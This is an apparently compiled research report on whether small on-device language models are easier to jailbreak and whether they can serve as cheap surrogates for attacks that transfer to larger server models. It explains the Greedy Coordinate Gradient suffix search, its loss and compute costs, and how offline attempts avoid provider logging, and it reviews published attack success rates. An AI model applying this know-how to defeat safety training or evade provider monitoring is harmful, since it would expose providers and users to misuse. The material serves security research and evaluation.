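# Small On-Device Language Models as Attack Targets and as Surrogates for Attacking Larger Models

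## What a small on-device model is and what it gives an attacker

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text and writes answers by repeating that prediction. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that store what it has learned and stay fixed once it is in use. A small language model has roughly 100 million to 5 billion parameters, few enough to run on a phone or laptop, whereas the largest models have several hundred billion and need several high-end processors. An on-device model's weights are stored and run on the user's own hardware, while a server model runs on its provider's machines and users can only send it queries.

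Small on-device models concern security researchers for two reasons. They may be easier to attack than large models, and they may also help attackers target larger models. Someone with a small model's weights can develop an attack on it using little compute, then try that attack on a larger model they cannot inspect. People often raise these concerns together, but they require different evidence.

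### Small models, and why firms put them on devices

The limit of 5 billion parameters is a convention. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the 59 small models it tests. *Is On-Device AI Broken and Exploitable?* (Nakka, Dani and Saxena, 2024) sets the limit at 20 billion, and *Less Is More* (2026), an account of fitting a small model into a mobile app, sets it at 3 billion. Other definitions are based on whether the model answers fast enough on consumer hardware, regardless of its parameter count, as *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) notes. A finding about "small models" in one paper may therefore cover models that another paper excludes.

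Memory limits how large an on-device model can be. A model with 4 billion parameters takes up 8 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 2 gigabytes at 4 bits. By 2026, flagship phones could run 4-bit models of about that size, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). In June 2026, Apple announced two on-device language models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 20 billion. The larger model keeps all its parameters in flash storage and activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time, so defining a small model by parameter count seems unreliable. The standard on-device model on Android phones is Gemini Nano, which is available on more than 140 million devices, according to Google (2026).

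Google's developer guide to AI in Chrome covers the four usual reasons for running a model locally: sensitive data can stay on the device, answers arrive without a round trip to a server, server costs fall because the user's hardware does some of the computing, and features work offline. However, *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), a study of small models that extract facts from text, points out that logs, telemetry and poor disk security can still expose what a user typed. The Chrome guide recommends a server model for complex tasks, and many products use both local and server models.

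Three methods make a model smaller. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16. Pruning deletes weights, or whole groups of them, that contribute little to the output. Distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Developers combine these methods. For example, Google distilled the original Gemini Nano from larger Gemini models and quantized it to 4 bits, according to the review *On-Device Language Models* (2024).

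### Refusals, jailbreaks and prompt injection

A model first learns to continue text from a very large collection, much of it from the internet, which does not specifically train it to refuse harmful requests. Developers then add safety training, which teaches the model, among other things, to decline some requests, a behaviour called refusal. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes the two common methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from written examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Safety training curbs a behaviour without necessarily removing the ability behind it, so an attacker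 can try to bring the behaviour back.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. For example, a cooking assistant might be trained to refuse every question about dessert. If a user asks it for a cake recipe, it refuses. The user then jailbreaks it by asking for a scene from a play in which a baker reads a cake recipe aloud, and the assistant writes the scene, including the recipe. People write many jailbreaks by hand, and search programs find others. An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens, often meaningless to a human reader, that a program finds and adds to the end of a prompt.

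Prompt injection has a different attacker from a jailbreak, and usually a different victim. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and any harm falls on other people. Suppose instead that a phone's owner asks the assistant to summarise an email, and the sender has hidden a line in it telling the assistant to recommend a certain bakery in every summary. A language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text, so it may follow the sender's line as if the owner had typed it. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and notes that the user is often the one harmed. NIST also uses the term "direct" prompt injection for users overriding an application developer's instructions, which overlaps somewhat with jailbreaking.

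Wang and colleagues tested models without retrieval, tools or other agent features. Their results therefore concern what a phone's owner can extract from the model, and don't measure what a stranger's email could make an assistant do.

### Three levels of access

Wang and colleagues classify attackers by what they can see. A white-box attacker has the model's internals and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in each part of the input would raise or lower the probability of a chosen output. The attacker can use them to guide the search for an input instead of guessing. A grey-box attacker lacks the weights but sees the probability the model assigns to every possible next token. A black-box attacker sees only the finished outputs.

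NIST defines white-box access more strictly, to include knowledge of the training data, and calls an attacker who knows the weights but not the data grey-box. By that definition, a phone's owner never has full white-box access to the model on it. The missing data hardly matters for the attacks discussed here, because computing a gradient with respect to the input requires only the architecture and the weights. Here, "white-box" therefore means having the weights in a form that allows gradients to be computed.

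An attacker who has the model file cannot always compute gradients with it, because software for running models on phones often computes only from input to output. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that TensorFlow Lite, a widely used mobile framework, does not support gradients, so earlier attackers had used weaker black-box methods even when they had extracted the model from an app. The paper's tool converts the compiled model back into a form that supports gradients, and it succeeded on 92.6% of 244 models.

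White-box access can make attacks much more successful. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, reports a success rate of 89.03% for a white-box attack on converted models, against 10.23% for ordinary black-box techniques. The white-box attack used projected gradient descent, which changes an input in many small steps. This suits images, where a pixel can become slightly brighter, but a token can only be replaced with another token. The figures therefore illustrate the value of gradients but cannot be used to estimate success rates against language models.

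With language models, an attacker can often skip the extraction, because developers publish the weights of many small models for anyone to download. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) called Google's open model Gemma 4 the foundation of the next Gemini Nano, which was promised for later that year with further optimisation. An attacker could work on Gemma 4 and expect the phone's model to be a close relative, though perhaps not an exact copy. Phones with the same model version also run the same weights, so an input that works on the attacker's own handset may well work on someone else's.

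Outsiders can see far less of a server model than of an on-device one. They see its answers and sometimes token probabilities, which would make them grey-box attackers. The provider can also log queries, cap their number, filter inputs and outputs, and ban accounts. Wang and colleagues note that offline use of a local model leaves no comparable record. An attacker can fail ten thousand times on a laptop unnoticed, using only some electricity, but the same attempts against a server may well get their account banned.

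### Surrogates, transfer and the attack success rate

This difference in access makes the indirect route attractive. The attacker computes the attack on one model, called the surrogate, and then uses it on another, called the target. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one the attacker computed it on.

The idea of attacking a model through a substitute is older than today's chatbots. In the version NIST describes for classifiers and other predictive systems, the attacker trains a substitute model, computes a white-box attack on it, and sends the result to the target. Some researchers trained the substitute on the target's answers to their queries, while others trained several substitutes without querying the target at all. An attacker who downloads a language model can skip the training step. NIST considers models with open weights a feasible route to attacking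 closed systems.

Researchers measure both direct attacks and transfer by the attack success rate, or ASR. Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, a study of 13 small models, give the usual formula:

ASR = (number of prompts on which the attack succeeds) / (total number of attacked prompts)

It is harder to judge whether an attack succeeded when the target is a small model. The simplest method is a rule that looks for set phrases, such as standard refusals. Yi and colleagues found that small models sometimes replied with text unrelated to the prompt, which inflated the attack success rate (ASR) under such rules, so they used another language model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, as the judge. Wang and colleagues used a different classifier. A difference between two published rates may therefore be due as much to the judges as to the models.

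In an invented example using the dessert rule, an attacker has 100 dessert requests that a server model and two small models, A and B, all refuse. The attacker uses model A to compute a suffix for each request, records how many of the altered requests succeed on A, and sends all 100 altered requests to the server model. The attacker then repeats the process with model B.

| Surrogate | ASR on the surrogate | ASR of the same prompts on the server model |
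|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 of 100 (90%) | 9 of 100 (9%) |
| Model B | 30 of 100 (30%) | 27 of 100 (27%) |

Model A is three times as easy to break as model B but only a third as useful against the server. The reported transfer rate also depends on the denominator. If every prompt that succeeded on the server had also worked on the surrogate, counting only the prompts that worked on the surrogate would give transfer rates of 10% for A (9 of 90) and 90% for B (27 of 30) from the same experiment.

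### Two claims that can come apart

The claim that small language models are easier to attack than large ones is about how the middle column of the table compares with the same measurement on larger models. The claim that an attack computed on a small model also works on a larger, closed one is about the right-hand column, and the number in one column does not determine the number in the other.

A real model could resemble A if its safety training is weak. Almost any disturbance will break that training, and there is no obvious reason for a suffix that exploits a quirk of one weak model to work on another. Some models barely need an attack, since 37.3% of those that Wang and colleagues tested answered more than half of the harmful requests put to them directly. On a model like that, a search will often succeed with a suffix that never had to overcome a refusal. A real model B would resist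 most attempts, but its refusals would work much like the target's, so the few suffixes that defeated it would have a fair chance of defeating the target too. The attacker can tolerate a low success rate against B because the failures happen in private.

These are reasons to expect a gap, but they are not measurements of one. The nearest empirical support comes from predictive systems. NIST cites work by Demontis and colleagues, who found that transfer depends mainly on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is. The surrogate's own vulnerability is not one of these main factors. The same factors may or may not govern transfer between language models.

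A study would have to run the same attacks on large and small models, with the same prompts and the same judge, to support the claim about ease of attack. Comparisons within one model family are the most informative because the models' training is more alike, though a developer may still have distilled the small model from the large one and trained the two differently. The study should also report how often each model answers the request without an attack, since a model that never refuses doesn't need to be jailbroken. It should also check whether the answers are usable. Wang and colleagues measured fluency and repetition because they found that some small models keep repeating the same harmful sentence.

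A test of transfer needs a different design. The attacker must finish computing the attack before any contact with the target, and researchers should compare the results with two baselines, the plain request and the request followed by a random suffix of the same length. Without these baselines, an answer the target would have given anyway would be counted as a successful transfer. To show that a small surrogate is good enough, researchers should also compute the attack on a larger surrogate and compare the results. They should test several surrogates against each of several targets, because any surrogate looks effective against a weak target. If the conclusion is about server models, at least one target has to be a server model with its filters running, and researchers should record its version and the date. A larger open model in the researchers' own laboratory can show that attacks transfer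 between models of different sizes, but it lacks the provider's defences.

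## How a gradient search finds a suffix, and what it costs on a small model

An attacker with a small model's weights still has to find a suffix that works, whether the model is the target or a surrogate. The best-known method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) published in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG starts from an arbitrary suffix and improves it one token at a time, using gradients to choose which replacements to try. The compute needed for each step grows roughly in proportion to the size of the model, so small models are attractive to search on.

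### Why text is harder to attack than images

Gradients describe the effect of very small changes. An attacker can change a pixel slightly but not a token, because tokens are discrete and there is nothing to type between "lunch" and "meeting". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and an attacker with the weights could adjust those numbers smoothly. But the adjusted numbers usually match no token in the vocabulary, so the attacker couldn't type the result into a chatbot.

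The attacker also cannot try every suffix. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion suffixes of two tokens, and each extra token multiplies that number by 50,000.

This difficulty at first made chat models seem safer than they were. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) ran two earlier text attacks against Vicuna, a chat model tuned to avoid toxic output, and the better one succeeded at most 8% of the time. They then tried such attacks on problems where brute force could find a working input, and the attacks still missed it, so the low success rate was poor evidence that Vicuna was robust. When they altered pictures instead, models that accept both pictures and text produced toxic output easily. They conjectured that a better search would do the same with text alone, and GCG appeared a month later.

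Even after GCG, image attacks remained easier than text attacks. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) compared the two on Chameleon-7B, which accepts both kinds of input, and estimated that a successful image attack needed about a third of the compute of a GCG attack. Both attacks targeted the same model, so the difference comes from the kind of input and the search it allows.

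### What the search tries to minimise

A search needs a number to improve. What the attacker really wants is a reply that answers the request, but checking for one means generating a whole reply token by token and then judging it. Carlini and colleagues scored only the beginning of the reply, having found that a model which begins with harmful text tends to continue with it. GCG takes the same shortcut. The attacker chooses an opening, such as "Sure, here is a cake recipe" for the assistant that must not discuss dessert, and looks for the suffix that makes this opening most probable. Zou and colleagues write the goal as a loss, a number to make as small as possible:

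L(suffix) = −log p(opening | prompt + suffix)

The probability of the opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per token. If the opening consists of the tokens y₁ to y_H, then:

L(suffix) = −log p(y₁ | prompt + suffix) − log p(y₂ | prompt + suffix + y₁) − … − log p(y_H | prompt + suffix + y₁ … y_{H−1})

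A loss of zero would mean the model was certain to begin its reply this way. Because the attacker supplies the opening, the model can compute every term in a single forward pass from input to output.

Suppose the opening has three tokens. The dessert assistant is inclined to refuse, so it gives the first token a probability of 0.01. It gives each of the other two a probability of 0.9, given the tokens before it. The product is 0.0081 and the loss, with natural logarithms, is 4.82. A suffix that raises the first probability to 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged lowers the loss to 0.90. In *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in real searches. They traced much of GCG's difficulty to the first token of the opening, and part of its inefficiency to a loss formula that gives every token equal weight.

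Zou and colleagues considered using one exact, complete answer as the target, but a request usually has many acceptable answers, and the model may be more likely to give a different one. They also considered using only the first word, "Sure", but a suffix can produce that by changing the subject, for example by telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke. An opening that repeats the request makes this less likely, although the model could still write the opening and then refuse or continue with nonsense. Either way, the attack would fail even though the loss was low.

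To find one suffix meant to work on many requests, the attacker applies the same formula to several prompts, and optionally several models, adds up the losses, and searches for the suffix that makes the total smallest. Each added prompt or model requires additional passes.

### Why the gradient only makes a shortlist

To compute a gradient for a choice of token, GCG represents the choice as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for the token in use and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Only lists with a single 1 correspond to text, but the model's formulas also work for fractional values, so the loss has a slope with respect to each entry. The slope is the rate at which the loss would change if the attacker mixed in a tiny amount of that token. Subtracting the current token's slope from a candidate's slope gives an estimate of how much the swap would change the loss.

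A backward pass, which runs from the loss back to the input, produces all these slopes at once. Without it, an attacker with a ten-token suffix and a vocabulary of 50,000 would need about 500,000 forward passes to compare every possible one-token swap.

The estimates are rough because a slope describes the loss only near the current input, and a swap is a large change. One entry drops from 1 to 0 while another rises from 0 to 1, and the slope can change in between. GCG therefore uses the slopes only to shortlist tokens for each position. It randomly samples swaps from the shortlists, runs each altered suffix through the model to get its exact loss, and repeats the process from the suffix with the lowest loss. The search is "greedy" because each step takes the best swap found, regardless of how it affects later steps, and a "coordinate" is one position in the suffix.

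### A spam filter with two slots

An invented spam filter shows how the two rankings can differ. A café's newsletter keeps landing in the spam folder, and the owner may add two words at the end, chosen from "the", "thanks", "lunch" and "meeting". The filter gives these words 0, 1, 2 and 6 office points. It adds up the points in the two slots and computes:

spam score = (total points − 4)²

Ordinary mail has about 4 points in this example. Mail with too few points looks like advertising, and mail with too many looks like advertising stuffed with office words. The owner wants the lowest possible spam score and starts with "the thanks", which has 1 point and a spam score of 9.

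At a total of 1, the slope of the score is 2 × (1 − 4) = −6 for each added point. The slopes for the four words are therefore 0, −6, −12 and −36 in either slot. The table compares the change these slopes predict for each swap with the change the filter produces.

| Swap | Predicted change in score | Actual change in score |
|---|---|---|
| First slot: "the" to "meeting" | −36 | 0 |
| Second slot: "thanks" to "meeting" | −30 | −5 |
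| First slot: "the" to "lunch" | −12 | −8 |
| First slot: "the" to "thanks" | −6 | −5 |
| Second slot: "thanks" to "lunch" | −6 | −5 |
| Second slot: "thanks" to "the" | +6 | +7 |

The gradient ranks "meeting" in the first slot highest and predicts that the score will fall by 36, which is impossible because the score starts at 9 and cannot go below zero. The swap actually raises the total from 1 to 7, which is as far above 4 as 1 is below it, so the score stays at 9. The best swap, "lunch" in the first slot, is third in the gradient's ranking.

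If the owner always makes the swap the gradient ranks highest, the search alternates between "the thanks" and "meeting thanks" forever, because at "meeting thanks" the slope reverses and the top-ranked swap puts "the" back in the first slot. The owner does better by using the gradient to shortlist two words for each slot and then testing them on the filter. The shortlist for both slots is "meeting" and "lunch". In the tests, "lunch" in the first slot gives the lowest score, 1. A second round produces "lunch lunch", with a total of 4 and a score of 0.

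The gradient's ranking is inexact only because the filter's formula contains a square. If the filter just subtracted points from the score, the slope would be the same everywhere and the ranking would be exact. A language model has many layers of curved functions, and its tokens affect one another, so its gradient estimates can go wrong in more ways than this filter's.

### From HotFlip to GCG and after

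Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) note that attacks on linear spam filters date back to at least 2004. Their paper, *HotFlip*, brought the use of gradients with respect to one-hot inputs to neural text classifiers. The classifier they attacked read news stories character by character and sorted them into four subjects. The attack used one forward and one backward pass to estimate how much each possible character change would raise the classifier's loss. A search over several changes fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong answer.

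HotFlip built a separate attack for each text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues looked for one short sequence that would work on any text. Placing three unrelated words before positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The researchers also attacked the language model GPT-2, and a sequence they computed on the 117-million-parameter version worked on the 345-million-parameter version too.

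The next step came from research into what language models had already learned, not from work on attacks. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, searched for the prompt that would best bring out that knowledge. Their method uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, then scores each with a forward pass. With a prompt found this way, the language model RoBERTa judged the sentiment of film reviews with 91% accuracy and no further training.

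GCG is AutoPrompt with one main change to the search. AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and compares replacements only there, while GCG compares replacements across all positions. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of candidates per step and tried to make Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, output particular harmful sentences word for word. GCG succeeded on 57% of the sentences and AutoPrompt on 3%. GCG's lead was much smaller, 56% to 45%, when any reply that attempted the harmful task counted as a success. The wider search seems to help most when the model must produce an exact sentence, which a jailbreak seldom requires.

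Some later work no longer swaps one token at a time. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, let each position hold a mixture of tokens whose shares add up to one. Gradients can then adjust every position at once in small steps, much as with pixels. After each step, the method replaces every mixture with the token that has the largest share, measures the loss of the resulting text and keeps the best text so far. On five open models, it reached higher success rates than three earlier methods, and reached them faster.

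Converting a mixture to single tokens can still lose the improvement. In the café example, a first slot holding half "the" and half "meeting" is worth 3 points. Adding "thanks" brings the total to 4, which gives a perfect score of 0, but neither "the" nor "meeting" alone improves on the starting score of 9. Biswas and colleagues add a term to the loss that favours mixtures close to a single token. They also prove that their basic method converges to a point where the slope is zero, which need not be the best suffix. The proof covers only sufficiently smooth models and does not extend to the faster variant they ran.

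*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should report an attack's success relative to the number of computing operations it used. Researchers usually count steps or queries, but one step of a gradient search can require far more computation than one attempt with a ready-made prompt.

### What a step costs on 1 billion and on 70 billion parameters

A standard rule estimates the compute needed to run a model from its size alone. In a forward pass, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. The backward pass needs about twice as many, bringing the total to about 6N. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) sets out this count, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve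 with scale, still uses the same factors.

The rule leaves out some computation that depends on the length of the text, and Kaplan and colleagues exclude the vocabulary tables from N. It also assumes training, where the backward pass computes a gradient for every weight. An attacker needs gradients only for the input and can skip the weight gradients, so 6N is probably too high for a suffix search. These details don't change the comparison between models much.

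The table below also gives the memory for the weights, at two bytes per parameter. Its third row shows a hypothetical search step on a 100-token text, with one forward and backward pass to rank the swaps and 100 forward passes to score candidates. The numbers are round to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | 1 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass, operations per token | 2 billion | 140 billion |
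| Forward and backward pass, operations per token | 6 billion | 420 billion |
| One invented search step, operations | 20.6 trillion | 1,442 trillion |
| Memory for the weights at 16 bits | 2 gigabytes | 140 gigabytes |

The two models differ by a factor of 70 in every row. If a processor could sustain 10 trillion operations a second on either model, a thousand such steps would take 34 minutes on the small one and 40 hours on the large one. Ranking the swaps takes only 3% of the operations in the invented step, and exact scoring takes the rest. Zou and colleagues also say that the forward evaluations are by far the largest part of GCG's computation. Narrowing the field with the gradient saves a great deal of computation, but the attacker must still test many candidates because the gradient is inaccurate.

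Memory may be a harder limit than time in practice, because a slow search eventually finishes, while a model that does not fit in memory may not run at all. Ehghaghi and colleagues used single graphics processors with 48 gigabytes of memory. A 70-billion-parameter model would need three of these for its weights alone, and more memory for the intermediate results of a backward pass. Liu and colleagues kept to models with 7 billion parameters because of memory limits. A model with 1 billion parameters fits on an ordinary laptop, so the attacker needs no special access to hardware.

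In measurements on one model family, the computation needed for an attack grew roughly in line with model size. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG on three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, and recorded the average number of operations per prompt by the time half the attacks had succeeded. This took 20 trillion operations on the model with half a billion parameters and 400 trillion on the one with 7 billion. The larger model is about 15 times the size and took 20 times as many operations to attack, so most of the increase comes from the extra computation in each pass. They allowed at most ten steps, so these figures are for short searches. Even so, one run over 200 requests took between 3 and 10 hours on a single processor, depending on the model.

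On the 7-billion-parameter model, an attack that wraps the request in ready-made templates reached the same 50% mark with 23 trillion operations, about a seventeenth of what GCG needed. On the smallest model, it needed 8 trillion operations, compared with 20 trillion for GCG. Someone who only wants an answer from the small model on their own laptop would therefore have little reason to start with a gradient search. Using GCG on a small model makes more sense when the suffix is meant for another model.

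### What the savings buy

With the compute needed for one search on a 70-billion-parameter model, an attacker can run 70 equally long searches on a 1-billion-parameter model. The attacker can use that compute to try different starting suffixes, cover more requests or add surrogates to the total loss. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that more compute tends to raise success on the model under attack.

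GCG lowers the surrogate's loss on a chosen opening for the response, but it doesn't measure whether the suffix works on another model. The suffix will succeed there only if a low loss goes with a real answer and what lowers the loss on the surrogate also works on the target. More computing power improves the search but doesn't make either condition more likely to hold.

A second spam filter shows how a search can go too far. Suppose it gives words the same points but treats 3 as the normal total, so its score is (total − 3)². The owner cannot see inside it and runs the search on the first filter as before. The first swap, to "lunch thanks", lowers the second filter's score from 4 to 0. The next swap, to "lunch lunch", completes the search on the first filter but raises the second filter's score to 1, because it suits a peculiarity of the first filter.

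Zou and colleagues saw this pattern when they searched for a suffix on four open models at once. The loss on those models fell steeply in the first half of the run and only slightly in the second. Success against models outside the search rose in the first half but declined in the second. They interpreted this as possible overfitting, meaning that the suffix had begun to depend on details that only the surrogates shared. Their suffixes did transfer to commercial models, with success rates from 2.1% to 87.9% depending on the model. However, the surrogates had 7 and 13 billion parameters, which is too large to count as small in this report, so the result is not direct evidence about a surrogate with 1 billion.

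Ehghaghi and colleagues transferred GCG suffixes to Qwen3-8B, an open model standing in for a closed one. The success rate rose over the first few steps and then flattened, reaching 15% after ten. They conclude that the quality of the suffixes and the robustness of the target set this limit, and that more computing would not have raised it, but ten steps is a short run to support that conclusion. The paper also names two different surrogates, one with 8 billion parameters in its set-up and one with half a billion in its results, so the 15% is weak evidence about small surrogates in particular.

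An attacker who watches only the surrogate's loss can't tell when transfer has peaked. To find out, they would have to try suffixes on the target, where the provider can log and limit the attempts.

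## Whether small models are easier to attack

The evidence that small language models are easier to attack is strongest for the simplest attack, asking a harmful question plainly. It is much weaker for jailbreaks, some of which succeed more often on larger models. Models of the same size also differ so much in vulnerability that the developer's training choices seem to matter more than parameter count.

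Most of the evidence comes from three studies. Wang and colleagues tested the largest number of small models. Yi and colleagues tested fewer, but compared them with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Howe and colleagues varied size most systematically, but mainly in text classifiers, not chatbots.

### Plain requests and jailbreaks

Wang and colleagues tested 59 small models from 15 families, ranging from 135 million to 5 billion parameters. They put 70 harmful questions to each model, five from each of 14 categories, using 12 methods. One method was to ask the question directly, and five were gradient searches, including GCG. The other six used ready-made templates, random changes to a prompt, or a second language model that rewrote the request or steered a conversation. The researchers judged the answers with a classifier that had agreed with human judges about 93% of the time in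 earlier tests.

On 36 of the 59 models (61.0%), the success rate averaged over all 12 methods was above 40%. On 22 (37.3%), plain requests succeeded more than half the time. The average counts the plain request as one of the 12 methods, so a model that rarely refuses gets a high average even if the jailbreaks don't raise the success rate.

The researchers also ran two larger models, Qwen3-14B and StableLM-2-12B, through the same tests. The table compares them with small models from the same families. The SimpleAdaptive method puts the request into a long template and then searches for a suffix using the model's token probabilities.

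| Model | Plain request | GCG | SimpleAdaptive | Average of 12 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 35.7% | 51.4% | 41.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 24.3% | 74.3% | 60.0% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 22.9% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 20.0% | 67.1% | 95.7% | 40.6% |
| StableLM-2 Chat, 1.6 billion | 75.7% | 68.6% | 80.0% | 68.0% |
| StableLM-2 Zephyr, 1.6 billion | 61.4% | 72.9% | 67.1% | 63.3% |
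| StableLM-2 Chat, 12 billion | 18.6% | 58.6% | 94.3% | 51.4% |

The first column supports the claim that small models are easier to attack. The two small StableLM models answered plain requests three to four times as often as the 12-billion-parameter one, and the smallest Qwen3 model answered more of them than any larger Qwen3 model did.

GCG does not show this pattern, as its success rate was lowest on the smallest Qwen3 model and highest on the next one up. With 70 questions, a rate near 70% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the three larger Qwen3 models, on which GCG succeeded for 52, 49 and 47 questions, are too close to rank. The 0.6-billion-parameter model does rank below them, at 36 questions. GCG raised the success rate on that model by 16 points over the plain request, compared with 47 to 50 points on the other three.

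SimpleAdaptive reverses the trend in the first column. Its success rate on Qwen3 rises with every increase in size, from 41.4% to 95.7%, and is also higher on the large StableLM model than on either small one. Someone who tested only this method would conclude that small models are safer.

### Size among the small models

Wang and colleagues then ranked all 59 small models by size and by attack success rate, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed using Spearman's rank correlation. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones. They did the same with the amount of text in each model's training data and with its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A positive number means that models that were larger, trained on more text, or higher-scoring, depending on the comparison, tended to be easier to attack. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically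 significant after a correction for the 65 tests they ran.

| Method | Size | Training text | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | −0.21 | −0.49* | −0.71* |
| GCG | +0.16 | +0.19 | −0.14 |
| AutoDAN | +0.44* | −0.02 | +0.36* |
| SimpleAdaptive | +0.50* | +0.15 | +0.55* |
| Crescendo | +0.41* | +0.14 | +0.54* |
| Average of 12 methods | +0.11 | −0.24 | −0.33 |

Model size barely correlates with the average attack success rate, but larger models were significantly easier to attack with AutoDAN, Crescendo and SimpleAdaptive. All three methods depend on the model following a long or complicated text. AutoDAN repeatedly varies hand-written templates and keeps the versions that work best, while Crescendo starts a harmless conversation and leads it towards the request in stages. Within the SmolLM2 family, AutoDAN succeeded on 34.3% of questions against the 360-million-parameter model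 and 61.4% against the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

A correlation near zero could hide a real effect of size, because the models differ in many other ways. Different developers trained them on different data and released them over a period of two years. The 59 models are also not independent, since seven are successive chat versions of TinyLlama, all with 1.1 billion parameters. The significance tests therefore probably overstate the strength of the evidence.

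The average attack success rate varied widely between TinyLlama versions of the same size, from 25.7% on one to 58.8% on another. Models from different developers also differed widely. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B answered 21.4% of plain requests, while the latest TinyLlama answered 71.4%.

### Why a second study reached a different conclusion

Yi and colleagues conclude that smaller models tend to be less secure. They asked 13 small models and three larger ones the questions in five published collections, first plainly and then with five jailbreak methods. The methods were GCG, AutoDAN, one that hides the request in nested fictional scenes, one that draws a key word as a picture made of keyboard characters, and one that translates the request into other languages.

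In the published figures, jailbreaks succeeded against the small models 31% of the time on average. Two of the three larger models had lower rates, Llama 2 7B at 22.3% and Llama 3 8B at 21.0%. The third, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further on outputs from its own model, had almost the same rate as the small models, at 31.3%. The evidence that larger size protects a model therefore comes from only two models, both from one developer, and the same developer's Llama 3.2 1B had a lower rate than either, at 7.4%.

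Among the 13 small models, size and average jailbreak success are almost unrelated. Their rank correlation in the published figures is about +0.1, close to the +0.11 that Wang and colleagues found with a different set of attacks. Within Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the success rate rises with size, from 34.3% at 0.5 billion parameters to 41.9% at 1.5 billion and 50.4% at 3 billion.

For plain requests, the correlation in the same figures between model size and the share of requests answered is about −0.4. This suggests that the larger of these small models refuse more, though 13 models are too few to be confident. The trend again differs between families. The smallest Qwen2.5 model answered 7.9% of plain requests and the largest 0.8%, but Llama 3.2 1B answered 2.0% and Llama 3 8B 5.9%.

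So the two studies disagree less about size than their conclusions suggest. They disagree much more about how easy any particular model is to attack:

| Model | Plain request, 59-model study | Plain request, 13-model study | GCG, 59-model study | GCG, 13-model study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.4% | 2.0% | 42.9% | 2.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 14.3% | 1.4% | 47.1% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 12.9% | 7.9% | 55.7% | 80.0% |
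| Qwen2.5 3B | 14.3% | 0.8% | 54.3% | 80.0% |

Llama 3.2 1B was nearly immune to GCG in one study but failed on more than 40% of the questions in another. The researchers used different questions and judges, and probably different attack settings, any of which could contribute to the gap.

The choice of questions clearly affects the results. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the average success rate was 60.9% for questions about government decisions and 17.5% for questions about health, so a collection with more questions about government decisions will make every model look weaker. The exact figures are uncertain because each category had only five questions, but the confidence intervals for these two categories do not overlap. The researchers also tested their models on plain requests from five other collections, and broadly the same model families were weak or strong each time. Model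 rankings therefore seem more dependable than the success rates, at least for plain requests.

### When failure looks like safety

A jailbreak can fail because the model detects the harmful request and refuses it, or because the model fails to interpret the request at all. Both lower the attack success rate, and the second is more likely in a weak model.

In tests by Yi and colleagues, TinyLlama answered 63.8% of plain requests but only 8.9% of those with a word drawn in keyboard characters. When the researchers read the replies from TinyLlama and two similarly weak models, they often found meaningless phrases unrelated to the prompt, which the judge had classed as harmless, so the drop was not due to greater caution.

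Wang and colleagues saw the same thing in long conversations. The two MobiLlama models answered 52.9% and 64.3% of plain requests, but Crescendo succeeded on only 1.4% and 8.6%. To find out why, the researchers had another model score how relevant each reply was to the attacker's goal. The families that best resisted the complicated attacks also had the lowest relevance scores, and their scores fell the most between plain requests and jailbreaks.

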